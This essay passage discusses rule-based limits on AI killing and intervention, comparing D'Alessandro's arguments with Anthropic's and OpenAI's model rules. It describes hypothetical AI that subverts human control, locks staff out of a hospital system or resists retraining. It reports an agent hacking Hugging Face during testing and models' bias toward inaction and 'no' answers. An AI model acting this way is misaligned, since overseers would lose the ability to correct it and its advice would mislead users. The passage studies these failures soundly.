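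Under the fourth rule, "now" has to refer to the time of the robot's act, not the time of the victim's death. Otherwise the rule would allow the robot to set a bomb to go off tomorrow, much as Calvin's robot could drop a weight and then choose not to catch it.

The ban also has to cover more than killing. D'Alessandro suggests that a machine opposed to creating people might consider it permissible to sterilise everyone without killing them, or might persuade a few leaders to impose its views on everyone else. Whether his safer wording prevents either outcome depends on what the machine counts as impermissible.

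A machine could also find an exception in its moral theory. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a normally wrong act can be permissible if behaving well would make you a tool of evil. The guard robot might decide that the technician was turning it into such a tool. On W. D. Ross's view, duties vary in strength and must be weighed against each other, so a strong enough duty to prevent future harm could outweigh the duty not to kill the technician. To make the ban hold in her case, designers would have to keep the robot from weighing it against its other duties.

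A rule about the machine's own future killings also has to specify which machines count as itself. D'Alessandro argues that if you expected brain surgery to turn you into a murderous sadist, you would feel a special responsibility to prevent that future person's crimes. A system might regard an updated version of itself the same way. He finds duplicates harder to classify. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 counted every copy's killings as its own, any of them could kill an innocent person to stop another. The ban on killing in the present avoids this problem because it applies only to the robot about to act.

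### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies now publish rules for their own models, written mainly for chatbots and software agents, not armed robots. *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, but sees a place for strict rules where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may be unreliable, or where people could otherwise manipulate it.

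Anthropic calls its strictest rules "hard constraints". According to *Claude’s new constitution*, they cover high-stakes behaviours "in which Claude should never engage", such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. As worded, this rule forbids Claude from giving that help but does not require it to prevent every such attack, so the rule would not by itself justify breaking into a laboratory's computers to look for weapons.

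Outside the hard constraints, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh its priorities, generally putting safety first and ethics second. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic wants Claude to respect this oversight when Claude's ethics appear to conflict with it, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". This would rule out much of what D'Alessandro fears. If Claude expected retraining to make a later version do wrong, it would still have to let the people in charge retrain it.

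Anthropic says Claude does not have to obey anyone blindly, even Anthropic. Claude may disagree, but it should not act to undermine those with the authority to stop it. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models. The company also has models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution, so the document does not establish what rules a model built for military use would follow.

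OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. This matters because minimising harm, by itself, looks like a goal of prevention, and a machine could interpret it much like the expected-deaths rule.

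Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October revision with the previous text and found that the chain of command was fundamentally the same and the "red line" principles had not changed.

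OpenAI added more specific limits on models acting alone in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section called "No other objectives" and a principle that a model may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. Another principle told models to prefer reversible actions and to minimise and disclose irreversible ones. The October 2026 revision let users explicitly override the principle on side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets. The revision also added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

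Suppose an AI agent manages a hospital's drug orders and calculates that a new dosing schedule will kill five patients. Asimov's First Law would require it to stop the schedule, even against orders. Under either company's rules, it could warn the staff but should not lock them out of the system, even if they ignored a correct warning and five patients died as a result.

The argument for accepting that loss is that the agent may be wrong. Suppose locking the staff out saves five patients when the agent is right and kills one by delaying treatment when it is wrong. The lockout would then lower expected deaths if the agent was right more than one time in six, and a good agent might easily be right more often than that. But if it intervened whenever it was convinced that lives were at stake, anyone who could forge a convincing test result could get the staff locked out. Anthropic wants Claude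 to stay committed to oversight even when people try to persuade it that harmful behaviour is justified.

The two companies' approaches could fail in different ways. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach because Anthropic trains models to have long-term goals. Such a model might more easily conclude that it had to subvert human control for the greater good, as Asimov's Machines did. Anthropic ranks oversight above ethics to prevent this, but the ranking helps only if training makes the model follow it. A model with no goals beyond its instructions has less reason to rebel, but its safety depends more on those instructions being decent and on the model obeying its red lines.

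Both companies acknowledge that their models may not behave as intended. CNA notes that OpenAI made its revision after disclosing that an autonomous AI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

### A ban, or a habit of answering no?

A model may decline to recommend a killing because it favours inaction or tends to answer "no", rather than because it applies a ban on killing. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, some of which set costs and benefits against moral rules. In those dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than the people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question.

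If someone asks such a model whether the security robot should shoot the man outside the building, it may answer no and appear to respect a constraint. If asked whether the robot should hold its fire, it may answer no again out of the same habit, which amounts to recommending that the robot shoot. A model that applied a constraint would give the same advice however the question was worded. The models in these studies are now old, and answering a question about a dilemma is different from acting in one. Testers could, however, use the same method on newer models and on agents in simulations.

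Testers could also vary the probability that the man is an attacker. With five people at risk, a model that follows the expected-deaths rule should start to recommend shooting above 20%. A model with an absolute ban on taking more than a 5% risk of killing an innocent person should not recommend shooting below 95%, however many people are in danger. If the model switches at a different probability each time the testers reword the question, it is not reliably following either rule.
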